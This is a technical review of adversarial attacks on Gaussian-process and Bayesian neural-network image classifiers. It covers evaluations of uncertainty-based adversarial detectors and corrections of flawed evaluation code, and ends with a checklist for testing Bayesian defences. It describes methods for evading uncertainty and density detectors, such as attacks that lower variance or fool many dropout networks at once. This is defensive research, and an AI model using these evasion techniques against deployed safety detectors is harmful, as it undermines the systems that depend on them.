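Grosse and colleagues (2018) begin with a better rejection rule. They measured the latent mean and variance on held-out clean inputs, dropped a few extreme values at each end, and rejected any input that fell outside the remaining ranges. Counting rejected attacks as correct answers, they found that accuracy under ordinary attacks was generally above 90%. The main exceptions were the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack, which lowered the variance instead of raising it, and some FGSM attacks on spam, where accuracy was about 36%.

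They then wrote an attack that includes the uncertainty in its goal. It searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier confident in the wrong class without raising its variance:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\qquad v(x+\delta)\le v(x).$$

They call the results high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples. If we read the confidence as a probability, an HCLU example has a predictive entropy below 0.20, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two classes. Its variance is no higher than the original's, so it passes any upper limit on variance that the original passed.

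The search succeeded on every input in three of the tasks and on 93% of inputs in the task with 3s and 8s. This is partly because the formula for the posterior variance contains the positions of the training inputs but not their labels, so the variance is as low near training images of the wrong class as near those of the right one. An attacker only has to find a point where the latent mean has changed sign and some training data are nearby.

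Leaving out the limit on variance hardly reduced the perturbation the attack needed. Except on 3s and 8s, the average perturbations with and without the limit differed by less than 1, while the averages ranged from 0.64 for spam to 47.4 for 1s and 9s. But without the limit, the variance often rose, so a defender who relied on variance would have caught some of those examples. The attacker could avoid this by keeping the limit, which required almost no extra perturbation.

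It is harder to tell how visible the changes were. Grosse and colleagues describe the sizes as Euclidean, but a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 28 in Euclidean length, so 47.4 can't be a Euclidean length. The formula they print for the norm adds up the absolute changes, which would make 47.4 an average change of 0.06 per pixel. They say that the altered digits still look like their original class, but the examples they show are those with the smallest change for each class. Their attack therefore shows that a GP classifier can be confident and wrong about a digit that people still read correctly, but it leaves some doubt about how often the changes are that small.

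HCLU examples also fooled models that the attacker hadn't used. A Bayesian neural network labelled only about 5% of them correctly on 1s and 9s and was confident in many of its errors. But Carlini-Wagner examples designed to make an ordinary network very confident didn't make the GP especially confident, even when Grosse and colleagues raised the attack's confidence setting $\kappa$ from nearly 0 to 80. The GP therefore looks safe if you only test it against attacks that aim for high softmax confidence rather than high Bayesian confidence. In a later talk, Grosse argued that Bayesian uncertainty is easy to fool once the attack is adapted to it.

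Neither of these studies attacked a GP on top of learned features, so the HCLU result may not apply to the GPDNN. But I would be surprised if the GPDNN held up much better, because small changes were enough to fool it on CIFAR-10.

The weakness may carry over to a GP on features, because its variance also ignores the labels. Failed attacks can't prove that a model is robust, so *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) use proofs that cover every permitted change to the input.

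### Deep kernels and deep Gaussian processes in 2025

Researchers still put Gaussian processes on top of neural networks, a design now usually called deep kernel learning. *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes an RBF kernel on network features as a common choice and uses deep kernels to detect synthetic speech.

Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, tested a related family of models, which stack several layers of GPs instead of putting one on a network. They compared these models with ensembles of ordinary networks on predicting a property of protein structures and recognising epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings, and also distorted the input features. On undistorted data, one of the GP models was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was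 right. Under distortion, the ensembles, which are a simpler method, kept both their accuracy and their calibration better than the GP models. This was an easier test than the one Grosse and colleagues set, because the distortions weren't attacks.

The GPDNN's design is probably vulnerable to feature collapse, in which a network gives very different inputs nearly the same features. According to *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025), deep kernel GPs are notorious for this, and it makes their epistemic uncertainty too low. If an attacked photograph's features end up among those of the wrong class, the GP on top of the network cannot distinguish it from an ordinary member of that class, and its entropy stays low.

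## Experiments that enlarge the perturbation on Bayesian neural networks

In 2017 three research groups plotted the accuracy and entropy of Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) against perturbation size. Each found BNNs whose entropy on MNIST digits rose with perturbation size, much like that of Bradshaw and colleagues' GPDNN. The groups mainly used one-step attacks, so their curves don't establish what happens under stronger attacks or at the small perturbation sizes where labels first change. In 2018 Gal and Smith tested the manifold hypothesis more directly, on synthetic digits whose probability density they knew.

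### Dropout networks on MNIST

Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty, and Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, proposed a different training loss for dropout networks to correct this. Apart from a regularisation term, the loss is

$$-\frac1\alpha\sum_n\ln\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y_n\mid x_n,\omega_k)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where the $\omega_k$ are $K$ dropout samples. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary dropout training, which penalises every sample for its own errors. With $\alpha=1$, only the average prediction counts. If two samples give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 1.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A larger $\alpha$ therefore leaves the samples freer to disagree.

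Li and Gal trained dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, using $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and compared them with an ordinary network of the same shape. They averaged 10 dropout samples for each prediction. They first attacked the networks with FGSM, using step sizes from 0 to 0.5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. The dropout networks stayed more accurate than the ordinary network, especially with $\alpha=1$. At a step size of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabelled a 7 that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also made errors, but their entropy was high and kept rising with the step size.

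FGSM isn't designed to make a model confident in a wrong answer, so Li and Gal's second attack was a better test. It raised the probability of a chosen class, which drives entropy towards 0 when the attack succeeds. They moved every digit except the zeros towards class 0 in 40 steps of 0.01, so no pixel could change by more than 0.4.

After 40 steps, the ordinary network classified a 7 as a 0 with high confidence, while the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain. When a dropout network did become confident in class 0, the attack had made the image look like a 0 to a person as well, so the new label was arguably right. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from looking at example images for a single target class. Li and Gal call their results initial and note that attacks that minimise the perturbation can keep an image near the manifold.

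There is also some doubt about what Li and Gal measured. They call it predictive entropy, but Smith and Gal later described it as expected entropy. A rise in expected entropy would mean that predictions from individual weight samples had become less certain, not that they differed from one another.

### A more flexible posterior

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. In *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Louizos and Welling (2017) multiplied groups of weights by shared random factors and passed those factors through a learned invertible transformation called a normalizing flow. Weights that share a factor vary together, and the distribution over weights can have more than one peak.

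Louizos and Welling used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and averaged 100 posterior samples for each prediction. On clean MNIST digits, the flow model had an error rate of 0.7% and a dropout network had 0.5%. Under FGSM, the flow model's accuracy fell almost immediately to near chance, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. They wrote that the model at least "knows that it doesn't know".

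The dropout network stayed more accurate under attack, but its average probability for the predicted class was above 0.7. Its average entropy therefore can't have exceeded about 1.27, compared with a maximum of 2.30. A confidence of 0.7 is excessive only once accuracy falls below 70%, so the dropout network isn't worse at every perturbation size. But once both models are mostly wrong, the flow model's uncertainty is the more useful warning. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) repeated the FGSM test on MNIST and also found that dropout was the most accurate method under attack but overconfident in all its predictions.

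Dropout's lower entropy is partly a result of how dropout adds noise. If a unit stays on with probability $\pi$, the variance of its on-off switch is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which Louizos and Welling point out falls as $\pi$ moves away from 0.5. The variance is 0.25 when $\pi=0.5$ and only 0.09 when $\pi=0.9$. A dropout network's uncertainty therefore depends on a setting the experimenter picks, as well as on the data.

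Training can remove uncertainty too. Another of Louizos and Welling's models had a prior that favours weights near zero, and training made over 90% of the weights in three of its four layers negligible. The model was then overconfident on pictures of letters, which were not in its training data. Louizos and Welling suspect that too little randomness remained.

The results on colour photographs were much worse. Louizos and Welling trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and every method they tried was overconfident under FGSM. The flow and dropout models both had a test error of 16% on this task. They suggest that the higher dimension of the images makes it harder for models to be uncertain about adversarial examples, but they didn't test this. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task than MNIST, so dimension may not be the only cause. On the same two kinds of data, Pawlowski, Brock and colleagues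 (2017), in *Implicit Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, reported that another flexible posterior was the most robust of the methods they compared.

### Four inference methods and a noise control

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four kinds of BNN on MNIST.

| Method | Approximate posterior | Network |
|---|---|---|
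| Bayes by Backprop | Independent normal distribution for each weight, fitted by variational inference | Two hidden layers of 1,200 units |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | Independent normal distributions, updated as each piece of evidence arrives | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
| Variational matrix Gaussian | Normal distribution with correlated weights | Two hidden layers of 400 units |
| MC dropout | Random removal of units | Small convolutional network |

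The networks differ as well as the inference methods, so a difference between two curves may come from either.

Rawat and colleagues adapted FGSM to attack the averaged prediction of 100 posterior samples. If sample $i$ gives the true class probability $p_i$ and has loss $J_i$, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x J_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The attack gives the most weight to posterior samples that still classify the digit correctly, while samples that already give the true class a low probability have almost no influence.

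Accuracy dropped quickly for all four models, and three measures of uncertainty rose with perturbation size: predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio. The variation ratio is the share of samples that don't vote for the most popular class, so if 70 of 100 samples label an image a 7, it is 0.3. With probabilistic backpropagation, uncertainty rose sharply even when the perturbation was too small to see. This is the main exception in these studies to the pattern that high entropy comes with large perturbations. But the same model was very confident on some kinds of meaningless noise.

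Rawat and colleagues conclude that BNNs under attack are confident in the class they predict but uncertain about the prediction itself. If the confidence comes from the averaged prediction, it can't be very high while mutual information is also high, because mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy. For example, if the top class of ten has a probability of 99%, the entropy is at most 0.08 nats, so the mutual information is also at most 0.08 nats.

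Rawat and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the digits. Accuracy fell much more slowly than under attack, dropping sharply only when the noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.5, but uncertainty rose similarly. They take this similarity as a sign that BNNs treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data. However, a detector that relies on uncertainty will raise false alarms on noisy digits that the network still classifies correctly.

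### Smaller perturbations and iterated attacks

A perturbation of 0.5 per pixel can turn any MNIST digit into the same blank grey square. FGSM doesn't produce that square, but no classifier could be right about every image within this limit, and near-maximal entropy is a sensible response to many of them. High entropy at perturbations this large shows that a model can be uncertain about a badly damaged image. Small perturbations would matter more to an attacker, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors in an ordinary MNIST network at average distances equivalent to less than 0.05 per pixel.

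The early curves also give little evidence about iterated attacks, apart from Li and Gal's targeted test. In a more recent MNIST experiment, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that a Bayesian model with no added defence did well on clean digits but degraded sharply as the attack grew stronger. The model was wrong on some images and very uncertain on others, where the correct class was still among its likely answers.

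The early finding still appears in some applications. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) attacked an image of a class that the model had recognised with an uncertainty of 0.222. PGD with limits of 0.02 and 0.03 and FGSM with limits up to 0.05 produced wrong labels and much higher uncertainty, with a stronger effect from PGD. These perturbations are far smaller than 0.5, which makes the result more relevant to real attacks. But a few illustrative images can't show how often uncertainty would rise, and some clean images that the model classified correctly also had high uncertainty.

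Feng and colleagues later ran a broader test, attacking HMC, dropout and variational networks with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used each dataset's standard perturbation limits and also smaller ones.

### How the average can rise while single inputs stay confident

Many of these plots show average entropy, which can rise even if entropy is low on the successful attacks. As an attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, entropy climbs towards 0.69, then falls again once the wrong class has a clear lead. Because images cross the boundary at different perturbation sizes, a few are near a tie at any given size, and they can raise the average for the whole set.

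In an invented example, a confident prediction has an entropy of 0.05, whether it is right or wrong, and a near-tie has an entropy of 0.69.

| Perturbation | Confident and right | Near a tie | Confident and wrong | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Small | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.24 |

Average entropy rises almost fivefold, yet the network confidently misclassifies a fifth of the images at the medium perturbation size. A detector that flagged every image with entropy above 0.5 would catch the near-ties but miss all of these errors.

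The average entropy limits how many predictions can be fully confident. If the average over $K$ classes is $\bar H$, the share of inputs with zero entropy is at most $1-\bar H/\ln K$. For ten classes, an average of 2.2 allows at most 4%, while an average of 1.15 allows up to half. The near-maximal entropy of Louizos and Welling's flow model is therefore good evidence that the model is uncertain about nearly every image at that perturbation size, but an average near half the maximum is compatible with many confident errors.

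Separate curves for correct and incorrect predictions are more informative. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) plots them for non-Bayesian CIFAR-10 networks and concludes that networks with ordinary supervised training are more prone to overconfident errors than networks trained by reinforcement learning. The proposed reason is that attack steps on supervised networks keep pointing in much the same direction and gain more at each step, so the network quickly favors the wrong class by a wide margin.

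Another remedy is to show the whole distribution. Louizos and Welling did so for unfamiliar letters, where an ordinary network's median entropy was almost zero, but plotted only averages for adversarial digits. Rawat and colleagues plotted the probability of the predicted class against each uncertainty measure, with one point per image. Their plots for adversarial digits at 0.5 per pixel looked much like those for digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. They made these adversarial digits against a separate ordinary network, so the plots don't show how confident a BNN can be when an attacker targets it directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tracked how the distribution of entropy shifts at each perturbation size.

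### HMC on synthetic digits with a known density

Nobody knows the density of real photographs or digits, so a rise in entropy doesn't by itself show that an image has left the data manifold. Gal and Smith therefore built a synthetic dataset with a known density, Manifold MNIST. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each digit to two coordinates and kept the coordinates of the 0s, 1s and 4s. They then centred a small Gaussian on each of these points and summed the Gaussians to get a density. They drew 5,000 points from this density and decoded them into training images.

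They first attacked an ordinary network and calculated the density of the images during the attack. On average, the density fell as the images became adversarial, even while they still resembled the originals. This supports the manifold hypothesis for that dataset, but the fall in density isn't specific to attacks. The density is highest for images the decoder could produce, so random speckle should lower it too.

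They then ran HMC on a LeNet network and evaluated it on images decoded from an evenly spaced grid of the two coordinates. Mutual information was high where density was low, as their theorem implies for an idealised network. Since HMC is the most faithful approximation available, this is better evidence for the Bayesian argument than any dropout curve. But the decoder made every image on the grid, so the comparison covers only two directions of variation. An attacker can change all 784 pixels, including in ways the decoder would never produce.

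Finally, Gal and Smith attacked the HMC network itself. They used the momentum iterative method (MIM), an iterated gradient attack that combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps, and compared it with random noise of the same size. With three classes, the maximum entropy is 1.10.

| Model | Limit per pixel | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy under attack | Average entropy under noise |
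|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC network | 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC network | 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary network | 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network | 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At a perturbation size of 0.1, the two networks had almost the same entropy under attack. The attack changed about half of the ordinary network's labels at that size, so many images were probably still close to a boundary. At 0.2 it pushed nearly all the images well past the boundary, and the ordinary network's entropy fell to 0.03. The HMC network's entropy kept rising, a difference that an experiment stopping at 0.1 would not have shown.

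The attack changed only slightly more of the HMC network's labels than noise did, which Gal and Smith take as a sign that the attack failed. The difference was small partly because noise changed more labels on this network than on the ordinary one (23% versus 3% at the larger size). Entropy was also nearly the same under attack and under noise at 0.2, so it could be used to detect that something was wrong with an image but could hardly distinguish an attack from noise.

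These averages don't show whether the successful attacks produced uncertain predictions. The average entropy could be 0.59, out of a maximum of 1.10, even if up to 46% of the images had zero entropy, and only 32% of the images changed label. It would be surprising if all of those errors were confident, but ruling that out would require a separate entropy figure for the errors.

The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Gal and Smith drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient calculation, so successive steps used gradients from different networks. They chose MIM because it works well with noisy gradients. Averaging over several networks at each step gives a steadier direction, and Feng and colleagues later averaged over ten.

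### Blending two digits

Smith and Gal also tested the manifold hypothesis without an attack, by blending digits. To check that their result held beyond a few examples, they took 3,000 random pairs of MNIST test digits from different classes and evaluated the image halfway between the digits in each pair. Blending in pixel space superimposes the two digits, while blending in the autoencoder's latent space (its compressed coordinates) produces plausible handwriting. Mutual information again separated the two kinds of image, but predictive entropy again did not.

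The experiment assumes that the autoencoder's blends stay on the manifold, which is plausible for simple digits but harder to check for photographs. The results also show a gap in the earlier curves. Clean MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so comparing adversarial digits only with clean ones makes predictive entropy look better at detecting adversarial inputs than it is. Smith and Gal suspect that this is why earlier researchers hadn't noticed the problem.

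A blend of two digits is far from either one, and nobody has optimised it to fool the model. The blends therefore support the claim that mutual information rises on some images off the manifold, but not that it rises on all of them.

### Holes in dropout uncertainty

The holes in Smith and Gal's map of a dropout network's uncertainty are counterexamples to the claim that Bayesian models stay uncertain off the data manifold. In one hole, the network labelled a meaningless squiggle a 2 with high confidence. Near the training digits, mutual information was low and predictive entropy was high only between the classes, as it should be. In some regions far from the digits, predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, which means the dropout samples gave similar, uncertain predictions.

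Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on the same kind of map. In some places dropout's mutual information was zero while HMC's wasn't, which suggests that the approximation caused those holes. They also used the map for an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker queries the model at every point of a grid, finds the points where the model is confident, and decodes those furthest from any training digit. This produced nonsense images with over 90% confidence in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images.

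Pooling several dropout networks filled some of the holes and brought the mutual information closer to HMC's. An ensemble of ordinary networks left more holes than the dropout ensemble, so the improvement did not come only from training several networks.

The ensemble helped less against MIM. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attack changed 37% of a single dropout network's labels on MNIST and 26% of the labels of an ensemble of four. At 0.175, the figures were 91% and 79%. The map shows only images that the decoder can generate, while a gradient attack can also search for confident errors in all other directions.

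## Uncertainty as a detector: the trials and their re-examination

In two early trials, a dropout network's uncertainty separated adversarial images from harmless ones fairly well, but neither result has held up. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) combined dropout uncertainty with an estimate of data density. Within months, Carlini and Wagner evaded this detector with an attack designed to defeat it (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017). In 2018 Smith and Gal reported that mutual information could detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the code, and after they corrected them, detection was no better than chance.

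### Dropout variance and feature density

Feinman and colleagues gave every image two scores. One is the variance of the predicted probabilities across 50 dropout passes, summed over the classes. If pass $t$ gives the probabilities $\hat y_t$, the score is

$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t\|^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big\|^2 .$$

The score is 0 when all the passes agree, even on a wrong class. Two passes that give (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) score 0.48, and their mutual information is 0.64. Smith and Gal later showed that the variance score is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so a test of one measure is a reasonable guide to the other.

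The density score compares an image's features $h(x)$, taken from the last hidden layer, with those of the training images $X_c$ in the predicted class:

$$\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{s\in X_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Like the GPDNN's kernel, this score is high near the training features and falls towards zero with distance from them. It may miss an attacked image whose features are close to those of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues hoped that dropout would catch some of those cases.

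They altered only images that the network had classified correctly, and they treated images with equally large random noise as harmless. A logistic regression on the two scores separated adversarial images from the rest with an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on the house-number photographs and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. They trained the regression on examples of the same attacks, which made the test easier than detecting an unknown attack.

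Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), a variant of PGD. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued well past that point.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose (MNIST) | Uncertainty rose (CIFAR-10) | Density fell (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM, continued past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
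| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

When BIM continued to perturb CIFAR-10 images after they were misclassified, dropout uncertainty rose on only 4% of them. Just past a class boundary, dropping a few units can change the predicted class, so the dropout passes disagree, but further from the boundary they agree on the wrong class. The detector that combined uncertainty with density still had an AUC of 0.95 on these images, presumably because density fell on nearly all of them.

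The extra steps did increase the perturbation's average Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 from 0.48 to 2.14, which is more than the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel allows. But the result already showed in 2017 that an attacker could lower dropout uncertainty without targeting it, by running an ordinary attack for longer.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, counting Feinman and colleagues' two scores as separate detectors. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows only how the defender built and trained it, and one who knows everything about it. The attacker with full knowledge could evade all ten.

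The dropout detector did well against attackers who didn't know about it. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of MNIST digits altered by FGSM or by another simple attack, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean digits. It caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the detector mostly failed. They treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose score exceeded the other ten whenever the uncertainty was above the threshold, and ran their usual attack on the combined function. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs, so an experimenter who stopped there might have called it fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failure to the search. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant $c$ could balance it against the size of the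 perturbation.

They then dropped the uncertainty score from the attack altogether. They drew $K$ fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and looked for one perturbation that would give all of them the same wrong label:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

Here $\ell_{Z_j}$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss, computed from the logits of network $j$. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

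The image also gets past the detector if every dropout network gives the wrong class a probability of at least 90%. The variance of that probability is then at most 0.0025, and the variances for the other classes add up to at most 0.01. The total is therefore at most 0.0125, which is below the threshold of 0.02.

The attack needed larger perturbations than an attack on an undefended network. On MNIST their average Euclidean length rose from 2.05 to 3.68, where people may begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. They explained that an attacker has to fool many versions of the network at once, which is about as hard as making examples that transfer to a network the attacker has never seen. This gives little protection against an attacker who can make transferable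 examples. On MNIST, 90% of the examples they made for one dropout network also fooled another trained on different data, and the rate reached 98% when they made the perturbations 15% longer.

Density did slightly better than dropout on MNIST, where evading it took perturbations with an average length of 3.81, but it was useless on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack raised the density score on 80% of CIFAR-10 images. In the table above, by contrast, density fell on 92% of images under a Carlini-Wagner attack. The results probably differ because Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that sets pixels to their extreme values. Their CIFAR-10 perturbations had an average length of 2.70, compared with about 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's own attack on an undefended network.

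Another of the ten detectors shows how MNIST can make adversarial images look easier to detect than they are. It used principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary in the data. Adversarial digits had unusual weights on the last patterns, as expected of images off the data manifold. But those patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST and which typical attacks brighten slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between adversarial and normal images.

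### The cats-and-dogs trial

Smith and Gal also tested whether uncertainty could detect adversarial inputs among realistic photographs. They took a large network already trained on other photographs, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. Only the retrained part used dropout. The harmless images were clean photographs and photographs with random noise. The table gives the results for attacks that could change each pixel by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gal and Smith also used one of these attacks, the momentum iterative method (MIM), on synthetic digits.

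| Attack | Dropout network's labels changed | AUC, ordinary network's entropy | AUC, dropout network's entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| BIM | 90% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| MIM | 92% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An AUC of 0.07 means that adversarial photographs usually had lower entropy than harmless ones. This happened because an attack that keeps raising a wrong class's probability also lowers the entropy. Smith and Gal suggested that the dataset also contains many ambiguous photographs, which would have high entropy even without an attack.

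A detector could have exploited this by flagging low entropy instead of high entropy, which would have given an AUC of 0.93. An attacker could easily evade it by stopping the attack earlier, when the wrong class led by a smaller margin.

Mutual information and entropy can rank photographs in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Suppose every dropout pass gives an ambiguous clean photograph an 80% probability of being a "cat". Its entropy is 0.50 and its mutual information is 0. On an attacked photograph, two passes assign probabilities of 95% and 99.9% to the wrong class. Its entropy is only 0.12, but its mutual information is 0.016 because the passes differ slightly. The attacked photograph is therefore the more suspicious of the two by mutual information, even though its entropy is lower.

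The gap in mutual information is small, though, and the attacker can close it. If the attack continues until both passes give the wrong class a probability of 99.9%, the entropy falls to 0.008, and the mutual information can't be higher than that. Smith and Gal knew about this limit, but none of their attacks aimed to lower mutual information.

They also concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Their figures for this trial don't support that, since BIM changed 90% of the dropout network's labels but only 76% of the ordinary network's.

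### Errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the code for the cats-and-dogs trial and found three errors. Two of them affected the detector's scores.

The network contained batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features using their average and spread. During training, the layers compute these statistics from the current batch of images. At test time the statistics should be fixed, so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others. Smith and Gal's code left the layers in training mode and processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches. The scores may therefore have reflected which group an image came from, information that a deployed detector wouldn't have.

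The code also badly damaged the noisy images by clipping them to the range from 0 to 1, when pixel values after centring ran from about −104 to 131. Nearly every pixel became either 0 or 1, the images were very similar, and the network's mutual information on them was very low. Since these images counted as harmless, their low scores made the detector look better.

This error alone could account for most of the reported success. When there are two kinds of harmless image, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by the number of images of that kind. Suppose half of the harmless images were clipped and always scored below the adversarial images, and mutual information did no better than chance on the clean half. The overall AUC would then be 0.75, close to the 0.73 that Smith and Gal reported.

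The remaining error was a second softmax, which weakened the attack. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software takes logits as input and applies another. For two classes, this turns a completely certain prediction of (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27), so the attack works from distorted predictions.

Feng and colleagues corrected all three errors and repeated the trial with changes of up to 10 out of 255 per pixel. They measured selective accuracy, which should rise as a working detector rejects more inputs. With the ten-step PGD attack that the original trial had intended, selective accuracy stayed essentially flat, so rejecting uncertain images was no better than rejecting images at random. With 40 steps it fell, because the network rejected more clean images than adversarial ones. Mutual information did no better than predictive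 entropy.

They also built a stronger attack because the gradients had become very small during the 40-step attack. The stronger attack first fools the network with dropout switched off, then uses another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. Accuracy under this attack was 2%, and the detector failed completely.

Feng and colleagues didn't calculate a corrected AUC, so the 0.73 can't be compared directly with a new figure. The 0.07 for entropy comes from the same faulty code and is also unreliable. But the corrected runs still showed the effect it illustrates, that the network is more certain on attacked images than on clean ones.

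### Corrected accuracy claims

In the same review, Feng and colleagues re-evaluated the experiments that Carbone and colleagues offered in support of their argument about cancelling gradients, using changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Those experiments measured accuracy on MNIST instead of detection.

| Inference method | Attack | Reported accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
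| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the reported figures, the models were slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which was already a warning sign. PGD is the stronger attack, and a stronger attack that does less damage usually isn't working.

One cause was again the double softmax. Another was that the networks produced logits so large that rounding removed the gradient. If the correct class leads by 100, its probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then exactly 0 and the attack doesn't move the image. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while searching for adversarial images, which turns a lead of 100 into a lead of 1. They then tested those images on the original network.

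The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose, for example, that two posterior samples assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.000001 to the true class under one perturbation, and both assign it 0.2 under another. The average loss is 6.96 under the first perturbation and 1.61 under the second, so an attacker maximizing the average loss would choose the first. But the second does more damage to the BNN's prediction, because it leaves the averaged probability of the true class at 0.2, compared with 0.45 under the first.

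Feng and colleagues accept Carbone and colleagues' theory in the limit of infinite data and network width, and dispute only the experiments. The HMC result is the most damaging because a crude approximation such as dropout can't explain it. But it doesn't show that the HMC network was confident in its errors. Feng and colleagues tested confidence separately in their own benchmark.

They also re-evaluated a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a penalty during training to make BNNs more robust. Its evaluation code attacked a single randomly drawn network instead of the average. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although no pixel could change by more than 0.3, so every step moved the pixels to the edge of the permitted range. With pixel changes limited to 0.16, accuracy under PGD was 11.4% with the original code and 4.2% after correction.

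### A checklist for evaluating Bayesian defences

Feng and colleagues turned these failures into seven recommendations:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a BNN, this means attacking the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure that the attack software doesn't apply a second softmax.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and other random components on.
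4. Monitor the gradients during the attack. If they fall to zero, the attack has stalled.
5. Increase the permitted perturbation until the model breaks, and find out whether uninformative gradients were protecting it at smaller sizes. If it never breaks, attack one network from the posterior, or a few fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try a standard collection of stronger attacks such as AutoAttack.
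7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, attack its uncertainty as well as its accuracy.

Carlini and Wagner's earlier advice partly overlaps with this, but they also ask for tests on more than MNIST, published code, and the share of attacks that a detector catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. That last figure matters because a detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* reports that at false alarm rates of 1% or less, dropout and ensembles don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised to look familiar, and that even pure random noise doesn't trigger them.

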